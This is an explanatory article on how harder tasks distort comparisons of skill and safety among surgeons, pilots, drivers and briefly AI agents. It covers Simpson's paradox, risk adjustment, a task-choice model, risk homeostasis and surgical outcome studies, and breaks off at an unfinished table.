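# How harder tasks distort comparisons of skill and safety, from surgeons, pilots and climbers to AI agents

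## Skill, caution and difficulty in one accident rate

An accident rate is the number of bad outcomes divided by the number of attempts or another measure of activity. Hospitals, airlines and insurers use such rates to compare performers, and they usually treat a low rate as a sign of skill or care. This is sound only when the performers do similar work. People who become good at a dangerous job often move on to a more dangerous version of it, and their accident rate then depends as much on the danger of the work as on their skill and care.

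Suppose a surgeon, a climber and a pilot each improve for twenty years. The surgeon began by repairing hernias and now removes tumours that lie against major blood vessels. The climber has moved from short practice cliffs to remote mountain faces, and the pilot from clear summer days to winter nights. Each would do the old work more safely than before, but the surgeon's patients suffer complications as often as they did at the start, and the climber and the pilot have as many mishaps per climb and per flight.

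The *Japanese 2011 nationwide survey on complications from spine surgery* found complications in 10.3% of patients whose surgeons had less than five years' experience, 8.7% for surgeons with five to nine years, and 11.8% for those with ten to nineteen. The type of operation explains part of the difference between the newest surgeons and those with ten to nineteen years. Operations that fix implants to the spine had almost twice the complication rate of other operations (15.6% against 8.2%), and they made up about 16% of the newest surgeons' work but 30% of the more experienced group's. However, surgeons with five to nine years also did 30% implant operations, and they had the lowest complication rate of the three groups. Harder cases within each type of operation may explain the later rise, but the survey's counts are not enough to tell.

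Skill is how likely someone is to succeed at a task, compared with others who try the same task. Caution is how much weight someone gives to possible harm when deciding whether and how to attempt a task. Skill and caution need not go together, since a brilliant climber may ignore a storm forecast that a mediocre one would heed. Difficulty is how likely a task is to go wrong for someone of a given skill level, and stakes are how much harm follows if it does. A task can be difficult with low stakes, like a sixty-yard kick in American football, or easy with high stakes, like walking along a wide ledge above a fatal drop.

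An accident rate divides the number of accidents by exposure, the amount of an activity under given conditions. The choice of exposure measure can change a ranking. A long-haul pilot logs many hours for each landing and a commuter pilot few, so accidents per hour and accidents per landing may rank them in opposite orders. When exposure is counted in attempts, the rate is called risk per attempt. It is the share of attempts that end in failure or harm, and it does not adjust for difficulty.

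An accident rate reflects skill, caution and difficulty together. Skill changes the odds on any given task. Caution affects which tasks a person accepts and how they do them, as when a climber places extra protection or a pilot diverts to another airport. A 5% failure rate could belong to a poor performer with easy work, an able one with hard work, or a very able one who takes needless risks on moderately hard work.

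### A worked example

Suppose a novice and an expert each do 100 tasks, some easy and some hard.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90 tasks, 2% fail | 10 tasks, 20% fail | 3.8% fail |
| Expert | 20 tasks, 1% fail | 80 tasks, 10% fail | 8.2% fail |

The expert fails half as often as the novice on easy tasks and half as often on hard ones, but more than twice as often overall. The overall rate is a weighted average, in which the weights are the shares of easy and hard work:

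- Novice: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 1.8% + 2.0% = 3.8%
- Expert: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 0.2% + 8.0% = 8.2%

Almost all of the expert's failures come from the hard tasks. At these failure rates, the expert looks worse than the novice once hard tasks are more than about 31% of the expert's work.

A fair comparison gives both people the same case mix, or proportion of easy and hard tasks. Statisticians call this standardization. If half the tasks were easy and half were hard, the novice would fail 11% of the time and the expert 5.5%. With the novice's own mix, the figures are 3.8% and 1.9%. In this example, the expert's failure rate is half the novice's under any shared mix, because it is half the novice's on each kind of task.

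The reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. Karl Pearson described it in 1899 and George Yule in 1903, and a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson gave it its name. *Causal Confirmation Measures* recounts a much-used medical example in which one of two kidney stone treatments did better on both small and large stones but had a lower overall success rate, 78% against 83%. The better treatment had a lower overall rate because it was used on more of the large stones, which are harder to treat. According to *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, surgery succeeded in 72% of one size group and 88% of the other.

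For a reversal to occur, difficulty has to affect the outcome, and the two performers have to differ in how much hard work they do. The expert must also fail more often on hard tasks than the novice does on easy ones. If the expert had failed at only 1.5% of hard tasks, below the novice's 2% on easy ones, no mix of work could have made the expert look worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the probability of a reversal at no more than about 3%, and adds that the figure depends on the sampling assumptions. Those assumptions fit poorly in a workplace where managers give the hardest jobs to the best people, because skill and difficulty then rise together.

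Whether to hold difficulty fixed depends on the question. A patient who needs a particular operation wants to know which surgeon is safer at that operation, and should compare their results on similar cases. An insurer who must pay for next year's failures needs the 8.2%, because the expert will go on doing mostly hard tasks. This difference corresponds to the one between a confounder and a mediator. A confounder is linked to both of the things compared and makes one look as if it caused the other. A mediator is a factor through which a cause has its effect, as when experience brings harder tasks and these bring more failures. To estimate the total effect of experience on failures, an analyst must let a mediator vary, but to estimate the effect of experience on skill alone, the analyst has to hold difficulty fixed. The analyst cannot tell from the data which kind of factor is present, since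 both causal structures can generate the same numbers, and so has to know how people came to do the tasks they did.

### How experts come to do harder tasks

Sometimes people choose harder tasks for themselves. A climber who finds the old routes dull picks steeper ones, and may keep increasing the difficulty as their skill improves until they fail as often as they did at first.

In many jobs, someone else decides which tasks a worker attempts. Field-goal kickers in American football attempt a long kick only when the coach sends them out, and Pryor (2024) reported in *Why NFL kickers are more accurate than ever* that coaches had come to trust kickers with longer attempts. Over the first eight weeks of the 2024 season, the average attempt was 40.2 yards, the longest since at least 2000. Kickers also made a record 73.6% of attempts from 50 yards or more, an improvement that a success rate pooled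 over all distances would understate.

US aviation rules reserve some of the harder flying for experienced pilots. The eCFR's *§ 121.652 Landing weather minimums* raises the landing minimums by 100 feet and half a mile for airline captains with fewer than 100 hours in command of a type of aircraft, so they need better weather to land than more experienced captains do. A rule for another class of operator, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Pilot Operating Limitations and Pairing Requirement*, applies when the co-pilot has under 100 hours in the aircraft. The captain must then make the takeoffs and landings whenever visibility is three quarters of a mile or less, unless the captain is a qualified check pilot.

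At the university hospital in Dresden, trainees in pancreatic surgery did at least 20 low-difficulty operations under full-time supervision, then received harder cases and less supervision as they improved. Krautz, Haase and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,281 of the hospital's operations in *The impact of surgical experience and frequency of practice on perioperative outcomes*. The share of patients who died before discharge was 2.7% for novices, 5.5% for surgeons of intermediate experience and 2.8% for experienced surgeons. The rise between novice and intermediate surgeons doesn't necessarily mean that surgeons got worse after their twentieth operation, because the programme changed both the cases and the supervision at about that point.

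Chaochankit, Noonpradej and colleagues (2025), in *The Critical Transition in Surgical Experience*, followed one surgeon in Thailand through 1,123 operations. The hospital chose the team in advance, partly by how complex it expected the operation to be. When a senior colleague joined, 4.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.9% when the surgeon operated alone. High-risk operations made up 18.2% of the joint cases and 3.8% of the solo ones, so the senior colleague's presence was largely a sign of a dangerous case. The surgeon's complication rate also changed unevenly from year to year: 12.1%, 7%, 11.3%, 2%, 8% and 6%.

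Veterans also differ from beginners as a group because some people leave. If those who dislike the hardest work give it up, the people still doing it after twenty years will be unusually willing to face danger, and may have been so from the start. Comparing them with beginners could then make it seem that experience had made people bolder. The least successful can also leave. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that the heart surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after the state published its figures. More than 20% of surgeons in the lowest-scoring quarter left within two years, against 5% in the highest, according to California Healthline's *Report Cards Might Improve Health Care Quality*. When these surgeons leave, the average record of those who remain improves even if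 no individual gets better.

The difficulty of performers' tasks can show how they weigh harm only if they chose those tasks. If a regulation keeps a novice captain out of fog and the rota assigns a senior captain to land in it, this is not evidence that the novice is prudent or the senior captain reckless. Even chosen difficulty needs careful interpretation, because a surgeon who accepts a dangerous operation may have concluded that the patient would die sooner without it.

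Experts' cases are harder in some respects and easier in others. In *Not Only Caseload but Also Patient Selection Is Predictive of Mortality*, emergencies made up 14.4% of patients at hospitals that did many pancreatic operations and 28.2% at other hospitals, although the busier hospitals took slightly more transfers. *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection*, a British study of emergency repairs to the body's main artery, found that surgeons who did more than five repairs a year had older patients and more patients with previous heart surgery, but fewer in critical condition. When experts get easier cases, a raw rate makes them look better than they are.

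AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions with tools. People give more capable models harder work and watch them less closely, a pattern that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares to clients hiring a seasoned mountaineering guide for more difficult climbs. An agent's raw failure count is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a surgeon's, so *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, treats task difficulty and the agent's identity as two confounders to control at once.

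### Risk adjustment, matching and random assignment

Risk adjustment statistically corrects outcome rates for measured differences in case mix. An analyst records features that make a case dangerous, such as the patient's age and disease severity, and uses past cases to estimate how much each adds to the risk. *A Review on Methods of Risk Adjustment and their Use* names logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, as a way to weigh several such features together. The model gives each performer an expected number of bad outcomes, and the observed-to-expected ratio is the actual number divided by the expected one. In the worked example, someone with the novice's failure rates would fail 16.4 of the expert's 100 tasks, while the expert fails 8.2, so the expert's ratio is 0.5.

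Statistical adjustment can account only for what the hospital recorded. After Krautz and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, type of operation and year, the novices' odds of losing a patient were still less than half those of the intermediate surgeons. But only six of the novices' patients died, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The model included no measure of supervision, to which the researchers attribute much of the novices' good record, or of how easy a case was compared with others of the same type. In the Thai data, having a co-surgeon was still associated with 3.65 times the risk of death in hospital after adjustment. Chaochankit and colleagues suspect that case complexity contributed there too. If so, the adjustment missed some of it.

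Equal raw rates can also stay roughly equal after adjustment. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* reports that 12.5% of patients died whether a consultant or a resident (a doctor still in training) had operated. After adjustment, the residents' patients had, if anything, a slightly lower risk. Equal raw rates therefore don't prove that the senior group is more skilled but takes harder cases.

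Matching pairs each of the expert's tasks with a novice's task that is similar in the features that matter, and drops tasks that have no match. The method is easy to understand and needs no model of how risks combine, but two tasks that match on every recorded feature may still differ in an unrecorded one. Matching also runs short of data on hard tasks, where the comparison matters most. The novice in the worked example does only ten hard tasks and would be expected to fail two, so one more failure would raise the rate from 20% to 30%.

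When tasks are assigned at random, each performer gets about the same mix over many tasks, including the kinds of difficulty that no one has measured. Few hospitals would assign dangerous operations to beginners at random, so researchers look for quasi-random assignment, such as a duty rota that sends each patient to whoever is on shift, regardless of how hard the case is. Both methods give better evidence about skill than a raw accident rate does. But because the performers don't choose their tasks, the results don't show how cautiously they would have chosen.

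## Why failure rates can stay flat as skill rises

People who choose their own tasks can use a gain in skill to work more safely, to do harder work, or both. Their choice depends partly on how much more rewarding the harder work is, financially or otherwise. A short mathematical model shows when the failure rate should fall, stay flat or rise.

### A model of task choice

Suppose that a performer has skill s and that each task has difficulty d, measured on the same scale. The probability of failure is

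p = 1 / (1 + exp(s − d))

where exp is the exponential function. A performer whose skill equals the task's difficulty fails half the time. Each extra unit of skill divides the odds of failure by about 2.7, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies them by the same number. Psychologists score tests with this curve, which they call the Rasch model, taking s as the ability of the test-taker and d as the difficulty of the question.

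Attempting a task of difficulty d brings a benefit B(d), such as pay, reputation or enjoyment. Failure takes away L, the weight that the performer puts on failing, so a more cautious performer has a larger L. The performer picks the difficulty that makes

B(d) − L × p

as large as possible.

Now consider a slightly harder task. The benefit grows at the rate B'(d), the slope of the benefit curve. The probability of failure grows at the rate p(1 − p), the slope of the failure curve, so the expected loss grows at L times that rate. The performer gains by moving to harder tasks as long as the benefit is growing faster than the expected loss, and should stop where the two rates are equal:

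B'(d) = L × p(1 − p)

If the benefit is linear in difficulty, B'(d) is constant, and the p that solves the equation does not depend on s. A more skilled performer therefore takes on tasks that are harder by exactly the difference in skill, and fails at the same rate as a less skilled one.

With diminishing returns, each extra unit of difficulty adds less than the one before. An expert who moved up by the full difference in skill would find that the last part of the move wasn't worth its risk, so the expert moves up by less and fails less often than the novice. With accelerating returns the expert moves up by more than the difference in skill and fails more often. In general, one extra unit of skill raises the chosen difficulty by

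L p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) / [L p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) − B''(d)]

where B''(d) is the rate at which the slope of the benefit curve changes. The fraction equals 1 when B'' is zero, is smaller than 1 when B'' is negative, and is larger than 1 when B'' is positive. (This holds where p is below one half and the performer has found a maximum.)

The table gives an example for each case. The novice fails 1% of the time, and the expert has two units more skill and the same L.

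| Benefit of one more unit of difficulty | Expert's tasks, compared with the novice's | Expert's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.0 units harder | 1.0% |
| Shrinks by 22% with each unit | 1.6 units harder | 0.7% |
| Grows by 28% with each unit | 2.7 units harder | 2.0% |

A salaried technician who earns little extra for the hardest repairs probably belongs in the second row. A climber whose sponsors pay only for first ascents of famous faces may belong in the third. The failure rate stays perfectly flat only if the benefit curve is perfectly straight, which would be a coincidence, but a nearly straight curve gives a nearly flat rate.

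The solution for linear benefit is a local optimum, meaning it beats slightly easier and slightly harder tasks but not every possible task. The probability of failure can't exceed 1, so the expected loss can't exceed L, while a linear benefit grows without limit. A performer who could choose any difficulty would therefore do best by attempting a task they would almost certainly fail, so the model needs a cap on difficulty. In the linear example the cap can be very loose, because hopeless tasks become attractive only about 100 units above the chosen task, while an increase of nine units is enough to raise a performer's failure rate from 1% to 99%. With the accelerating benefit in the table, hopeless tasks would become attractive to the novice at about 13 units.

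If the cap on difficulty is below the level the expert would have chosen, the expert does the hardest available task and fails less often than the model without a cap implies. A tennis champion with no stronger opponents left to play is one example. Because p(1 − p) is never more than one quarter, a performer whose B' is more than a quarter of L has no reason to stop short of the cap.

### What a single failure rate can identify

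In the linear case with B'/L = 0.0099, solving p(1 − p) = 0.0099 gives a failure rate of 1% for novice and expert alike. The expert, who has two units more skill, would fail about 0.14% of the time on the novice's task, and the novice would fail about 7% of the time on the expert's. So on either task the novice would fail about seven times as often as the expert, even though their failure rates on their own tasks are equal. The earlier worked example took the mix of easy and hard work as given, whereas here the difficulty follows from what each of them wants.

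If the expert's L is halved and nothing else changes, B'/L doubles to 0.0198 and the expert's failure rate rises to about 2%, twice the novice's. The expert would still be far safer than the novice on any shared task, and has only become less cautious in choosing tasks. But an observer who had only the two rates might conclude that the expert was less skilled. In the linear case, the failure rate contains no information about skill.

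The failure rate doesn't isolate caution either. Doubling the reward for difficulty has the same effect as halving L, because only the ratio of the two matters. Overconfidence also has this effect, since performers who overestimate their skill by about 0.7 units will choose tasks 0.7 units too hard and fail 2% of the time while expecting to fail 1% of the time. A 2% failure rate could therefore come from an expert or a novice, and the reason could be carelessness, high rewards for difficulty or overconfidence.

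An analyst can make progress by measuring the difficulty of the tasks as well as the failures. Rearranging the first formula gives

s = d − ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If two people both fail 1% of the time and the tasks of one are two units harder, that person has two units more skill. To put the tasks on a common scale of difficulty, however, the analyst needs outcomes from people who attempted both kinds, or some other good measure of difficulty. Caution requires more information still: what the performer stood to gain from harder work, and what risk the performer thought they were taking. In some jobs researchers can get at caution more directly, as they have done with radiologists by separating skill at reading scans from the threshold for reporting disease.

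### When stakes rise with difficulty

So far a failure has cost the same on every task. In many jobs the harder tasks are also the ones where more is at stake, for good and ill. Suppose that the benefit of an attempt is v × exp(ad) and the loss from a failure is k × exp(ad), where v and k are constants and a sets how quickly both grow. The performer now maximizes

exp(ad) × (v − kp)

and the best choice satisfies

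a(v − kp) = k × p(1 − p)

Skill is again absent from the equation, so novices and experts fail at the same rate. This version needs no cap on difficulty if the loss from a failure (k) is larger than the gain from an attempt (v), because a hopeless task now has enormous stakes and attempting it would bring a net loss.

The expected harm per attempt is the probability of failure multiplied by the loss, or p × k × exp(ad). An expert with two units more skill than a novice chooses tasks two units harder, so p stays the same and expected harm is larger by a factor of exp(2a), which is 2.7 when a = 0.5. The expert does 2.7 times as much harm per attempt on average, despite failing just as often and putting the same weight on any given loss. The expected benefit is also 2.7 times as large, and a safety inspector who counted only failures would miss both differences.

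The opposite mismatch occurs if the loss grows with difficulty in this way but the benefit grows only linearly. A performer with two units more skill then takes on tasks only about 1.3 units harder, and the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. This would look like progress in safety, but the expected harm per attempt hardly changes because each failure does nearly twice as much damage.

### Difficulty as a mediator or a confounder

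In the model, skill lowers the risk of any given task but also leads the performer to take harder tasks, which raises the risk again. Difficulty is therefore a mediator of skill's effect on failure. When benefit is linear, the two effects cancel, and two extra units of skill leave the failure rate unchanged.

The estimated effects of skill and task difficulty depend on which change an analyst considers first. Suppose the novice first moves to the expert's task, which raises the failure rate from 1% to 7%, and then acquires the expert's skill, which brings it back to 1%. Skill appears to lower the failure rate by six percentage points. If the novice acquires the skill first, the rate falls from 1% to 0.14%, then returns to 1% on the expert's task, so skill appears to lower it by less than one point. Both figures are correct because they describe the benefit of skill on different tasks. Analysts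 who estimate "the effect of experience at fixed difficulty" should therefore state which difficulty they fixed.

A patient choosing a surgeon needs the comparison at fixed difficulty, but a hospital that is considering whether to hire a veteran, and expects dangerous cases to follow the veteran there, needs the total effect. An adjusted comparison would promise a fall in deaths that never arrived, because it would leave out the new patients. (Those patients might still be better off than they would have been elsewhere, which the hospital's own death rate can't show.)

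Difficulty is a confounder when a third factor brings skilled people and hard tasks together. Large city hospitals, for example, may attract both experienced surgeons and the sickest patients, without any surgeon choosing sicker patients because of their own experience. The extra deaths are then not an effect of experience, so an analyst has to adjust for difficulty even to estimate experience's total effect. Many workplaces combine the two arrangements, since surgeons get some hard cases because of where they work and others because they are known to be good. Adjusting fully for difficulty would then remove part of the total effect, while not adjusting would leave the confounding in the estimate.

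Research on discrimination faces the same problem. Redlining means refusing loans in neighbourhoods where a minority lives. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that an analysis of redlining that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no evidence of racial discrimination, even though the lender was using the neighbourhood to discriminate. Adjusting surgeons' results for the type of operation can hide harm in a similar way. Overconfident surgeons may perform dangerous operations on patients who would have done better without surgery. The adjusted figures compare these surgeons only with others who did the same operations, and so may make them look competent.

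Free choice also makes it hard to find a novice and an expert on the same task. Assuming linear benefit, equal rewards and accurate beliefs, a novice would choose the expert's task only if they gave failure about 15% as much weight as the expert does. Comparing volunteers at the same difficulty may therefore mean comparing cautious experts with reckless novices. If reckless people also work less carefully, the comparison will overstate the difference in skill. Assigning the tasks avoids this problem.

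### Average risk and the highest acceptable risk

In the model, the performer chooses from a continuous range of tasks. A surgeon more often has to accept or decline each patient who arrives. We may want to know the highest risk the surgeon would accept, but the average failure rate doesn't show this.

Imagine surgeons A and B will both operate whenever the risk of death is 10% or less. Half of A's patients have a 1% risk and half have a 2% risk, while B's are split evenly between 1% and 9%. On average, A will lose 1.5% of patients and B will lose 5%, although they apply the same limit. Surgeon C declines anyone with a risk above 5%, but happens to see only patients with a 4% risk. C will lose 4% on average, and so will seem more willing to take risks than A despite having a stricter limit.

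Economists call this infra-marginality, because the average includes cases well inside the margin where a decision would change. They know it best from Gary Becker's outcome test for discrimination. Becker reasoned that if a bank held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who got loans would repay them more often than white borrowers. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the outcome test as one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination, and says that infra-marginality has led to several attempts to repair the test.

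*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example from police searches. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, that black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and that officers know each driver's chance. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test, which compares these rates, would suggest that officers set a lower bar for searching black drivers, although they applied the same 10% threshold to everyone.

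Knowing the share of drivers searched as well as the share of searches that find contraband still isn't enough to tell which group officers discriminate against. In another example, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Simoiu and colleagues show that officers could be discriminating against red drivers, by searching them when the probability of contraband is at least 30% but blue drivers only when it is at least 35%. The same four figures could equally come from thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue ones, which would be discrimination against blue drivers. In the second case, the blue drivers' probabilities are more spread out, so officers can more easily tell the innocent from the guilty.

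Their solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make the outcome test misleading in practice. Different combinations of threshold and distribution can fit the same rates, so the method has to make assumptions about the distributions. Simoiu and colleagues assume that each one follows a standard family of curves, with parameters that combine a component for race with one for the department. A comparable study of surgeons would need data on the patients they turned away and similar assumptions about how risk varies among patients.

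People who choose their tasks freely would still accept a riskier task than usual, up to a limit. In the version of the model in which benefit and loss grow together, with a = 0.5, a performer who fails 1% of the time would accept a single task with up to about a 3% chance of failure if the only alternative were to do nothing. With a = 0.25 and the same 1% failure rate, the limit would be about 5%. If both performers were offered a task with a 4% risk, only the second would accept it, even though they have the same record and the same freedom to choose.

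### Wilde's risk homeostasis

Traffic psychologists have long argued about these questions, because drivers can make their task easier or harder at any moment by changing speed. Wilde (1982) argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk the population is willing to accept.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains the theory with the analogy of a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with a target level, which depends on the costs and benefits of risky and safe behaviour. When the risk seems lower than the target, they speed up or pay less attention, and when it seems higher, they take more care. Accidents affect how dangerous the road seems. Better brakes, wider lanes or more skilful drivers may change the accident rate for a while, as opening a window changes the temperature of a house, but only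 a change in the target alters the rate permanently. Actual risk can stay above or below the target only if drivers consistently misjudge it.

In Wilde's theory, the accident rate per hour on the road stays constant, rather than the rate per trip or per kilometre. A driver who doubles their speed while keeping the risk per hour constant halves the risk per kilometre. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes the large falls in accidents per kilometre during the twentieth century as compatible with the theory, because accidents per head showed no downward trend once Wilde allowed for periods of high unemployment.

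Risk also stays constant in the task-choice model, which doesn't assume a target risk, but only because the benefit is linear. *Considerations on speed selection and risk homeostasis in driving* reaches a similar conclusion using a general model in which drivers choose their speed to maximize utility. In that model, risk homeostasis is possible only under very restrictive conditions. Under more general conditions, drivers offset a considerable part of a safety improvement by driving faster.

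The main objection to Wilde's theory is that accident data rarely show a complete return to the old level of risk. Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, found all the data he examined incompatible with the theory and recommended rejecting it. He developed the case in a book chapter, *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), which sorts the evidence with a simple formula:

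actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety

The expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour, and f measures how road users respond. It is 0 if nobody responds and −1 if the response cancels the whole improvement, as Wilde's theory requires. We can also calculate f for the three cases in the table above, since better brakes resemble an increase in skill. Two extra units of skill would cut failures by 86% if the task stayed the same. With linear benefit, failures don't fall at all, so f is −1. With the diminishing benefit in the table, f is about −0.6, and with the accelerating one it is about −2.1, which means failures rise.

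The chapter reports responses of all these kinds. In a test on private roads, experimenters varied how fast a car could accelerate and asked its driver to judge the last moment for crossing in front of an oncoming car. Higher acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than those without, but kept a larger margin against skidding. The response to painted crossings was perverse, with about twice as many pedestrians struck there as at unpainted ones, relative to the number of people using them. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behaviour justified.

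Conclusions about safety can depend on whether researchers count crashes or measure harm, as one much-cited experiment shows. Researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net change in the number. The ILO Encyclopaedia presents the result as support for Wilde. In Evans's reading, the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so harm fell, though by less than engineers would have expected.

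A simulator study also supports the theory. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. gave drivers ways to respond within the simulated environment and found that the drivers overcompensated for a change in risk on specific driving behaviours. This is evidence of a strong response but weaker evidence for homeostasis, which requires the total accident risk to return to its earlier level without overshooting it.

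Evidence on seat belts fits poorly with both Wilde's theory and the task-choice model. A belt lowers L by making a crash less harmful, and halving L should roughly double the failure rate. Evans puts f for compulsory belt use between −0.1 and 0.2, which means practically no response. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites an experiment in which habitual non-users drove faster and followed more closely when made to buckle up, so some drivers may respond even if the effect on total deaths is small. Evans explains the weak overall response by saying that drivers react much more to how often something unpleasant happens than to how bad a rare crash would be. If so, people adjust more readily to difficulty they can feel than to stakes they seldom experience.

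Drivers with national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America crashed more often on public roads than matched drivers without one. Their skill may have encouraged them to drive more dangerously. But people who like danger may also be more likely to apply for racing licences, and they might have crashed even more often without the training. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because it includes no data on how the licence holders drove before they learned to race.

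### Fuller's task-difficulty homeostasis

Ray Fuller, another psychologist, proposed that drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving within a preferred range (described in Lewis-Evans, 2012, *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour*). A driver's capability depends on physical abilities, training and experience, and fatigue, emotion or alcohol can reduce it. The demands of the task depend on the road, the weather, other traffic and the driver's own speed. When demands exceed capability, the driver loses control. The preferred range varies with the driver's motivation and the purpose of the trip. When the difficulty drivers perceive falls outside that range, they correct it mainly by changing speed.

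Fuller defines "task difficulty" as demand relative to the driver's own capability, which in the model's notation is the gap d − s, not d alone. The probability of failure p depends only on that gap, so a driver who holds it constant while becoming more skilled becomes no safer per attempt. Fuller's theory and the linear case of the model thus predict the same failure rates, but for different reasons. Fuller says that drivers in his theory, unlike those in Wilde's, have no target for accidents and respond to how hard the driving feels.

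The main objection is that the theory is hard to prove wrong. Lewis-Evans notes that nobody has established how wide the preferred range is or what sets it. If a driver doesn't react when the road becomes harder, a defender can always reply that the difficulty stayed within the range. Lewis-Evans also questions whether drivers monitor difficulty continuously, since rival theories hold that drivers feel uncomfortable only after crossing some threshold.

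Fuller and two colleagues tested the theory by showing people videos of drives at different speeds. Ratings of difficulty and of how risky the drive felt both rose steadily with speed. The experiment showed that people notice difficulty, but it couldn't show whether they hold it constant, because the viewers had no way to slow down.

Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018), in *What determines drivers' speed?*, tested both points with 24 people in a driving simulator. They drove in lanes between 2.0 and 3.6 metres wide, at fixed speeds of 90 and 130 km/h and then at a speed of their choice, and rated their effort every 20 seconds. At 130 km/h, the average rating fell from 7.8 out of 10 in the narrowest lane to 1.4 in the widest. When participants chose their own speed, they drove faster in wider lanes, as Fuller's theory predicts. But they still reported less effort there, so driving faster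 had offset only part of the reduction in effort. Lane width affected the ratings less consistently at a chosen speed than at 130 km/h, scoring 0.80 and 0.96 respectively on a scale from 0 (no consistent effect) to 1 (the same ranking for every driver).

The same experiment weakened some of the original support for Wilde. In the 1960s, Taylor had measured the skin response of 12 drivers near London as a sign of tension, and found that it was about the same on slow, accident-prone streets and fast country roads. Taylor acknowledged that this would also happen if skin response had nothing to do with risk. In the simulator, skin response didn't vary with lane width even at fixed speeds, when narrower lanes made the task harder. Melman and colleagues found that the frequency of small steering corrections behaved most like something drivers regulate. It varied strongly with lane width when speed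 was fixed, and much less when drivers chose their speed. The participants were mostly students and faced no physical danger, and their effort ratings may have reflected the lane width they saw rather than the effort they felt.

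## Hospital records on which surgeons treat the riskiest patients

Surgery is a good place to test whether skilled people take on harder tasks, because hospitals record who operated, how ill each patient was beforehand and whether the patient survived. Rachel Kelz and colleagues (2019) ran one of the largest tests, using records from Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people. They compared new surgeons, in their first three years of independent practice, with surgeons who had practised for at least ten. The data covered general and orthopaedic surgery from 2009 to 2013 and included 68,036 patients of 2,119 new surgeons and 694,165 patients of 8,503 experienced surgeons in the same hospitals.

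The new surgeons had riskier patients than the experienced surgeons. Emergencies made up 53.9% of the new surgeons' cases and 25.8% of the experienced surgeons'. About a quarter (25.8%) of the new surgeons' patients were 85 or older, compared with 16.3% of the experienced surgeons'. Total knee replacements, which are usually planned in advance and rarely fatal, made up 16.8% of the new surgeons' operations and 47.5% of the experienced surgeons', according to *A National Comparison of Operative Outcomes of New and Experienced Surgeons*, a summary from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

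To measure how much these differences mattered, Kelz and colleagues paired 1,820 new surgeons with 1,820 experienced ones from the same hospitals and drew ten patients at random for each new surgeon. They made four comparison sets from the experienced surgeons' patients, each resembling the new surgeons' patients in one more respect than the last. The death rate for new surgeons is therefore the same throughout the table.

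| Patients matched on | Deaths within 30 days, new surgeons | Deaths within 30 days, experienced surgeons | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of operation | 6.2% | 4.5% | 1.42 (1.33–1.52) |
| Also type of operation | 6.2% | 5.1% | 1.24 (1.16–1.32) |
| Also emergency admission | 6.2% | 5.6% | 1.12 (1.05–1.19) |
| Also other illnesses and risk factors | 6.2% | 5.9% | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) |

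The gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Matching on the type of operation removed 0.6 of the original 1.7 percentage points, emergency admission removed 0.5 and the patients' health removed 0.3. These amounts could have been different if the matching had been done in another order. After matching on only the type of operation and emergency status, the new surgeons' patients still had 12% higher odds of death, although Penn LDI attributes the difference to those two factors.

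The result doesn't prove that new surgeons are just as safe, since the last interval includes odds up to 16% higher. Even after matching, new surgeons' patients also spent longer under anaesthetic (155 minutes against 138) and cost $1,257 more to treat over 30 days.

In Kelz's data, new surgeons treated riskier patients than experienced surgeons did, which contradicts the premise that experienced surgeons take the riskier patients, at least for this kind of surgery. This is probably because established surgeons get more referrals for planned operations, while new surgeons do more emergency work. If so, the difference in risk is weak evidence of how cautious either group is, because the new surgeons did not choose those cases.

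### How to calculate an observed-to-expected ratio

Most studies of heart surgeons measure the difficulty of a case by the patient's predicted risk of death. The predictions also supply the expected deaths in the observed-to-expected ratio, which for deaths is also called the standardized mortality ratio. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* describes the usual calculation. An analyst sorts a large reference population into groups with similar risk factors, finds the death rate in each group, and applies those rates to one hospital's patients. The same method works for a single surgeon, as in this invented example:

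| Patients | Death rate in the reference population | This surgeon's patients | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
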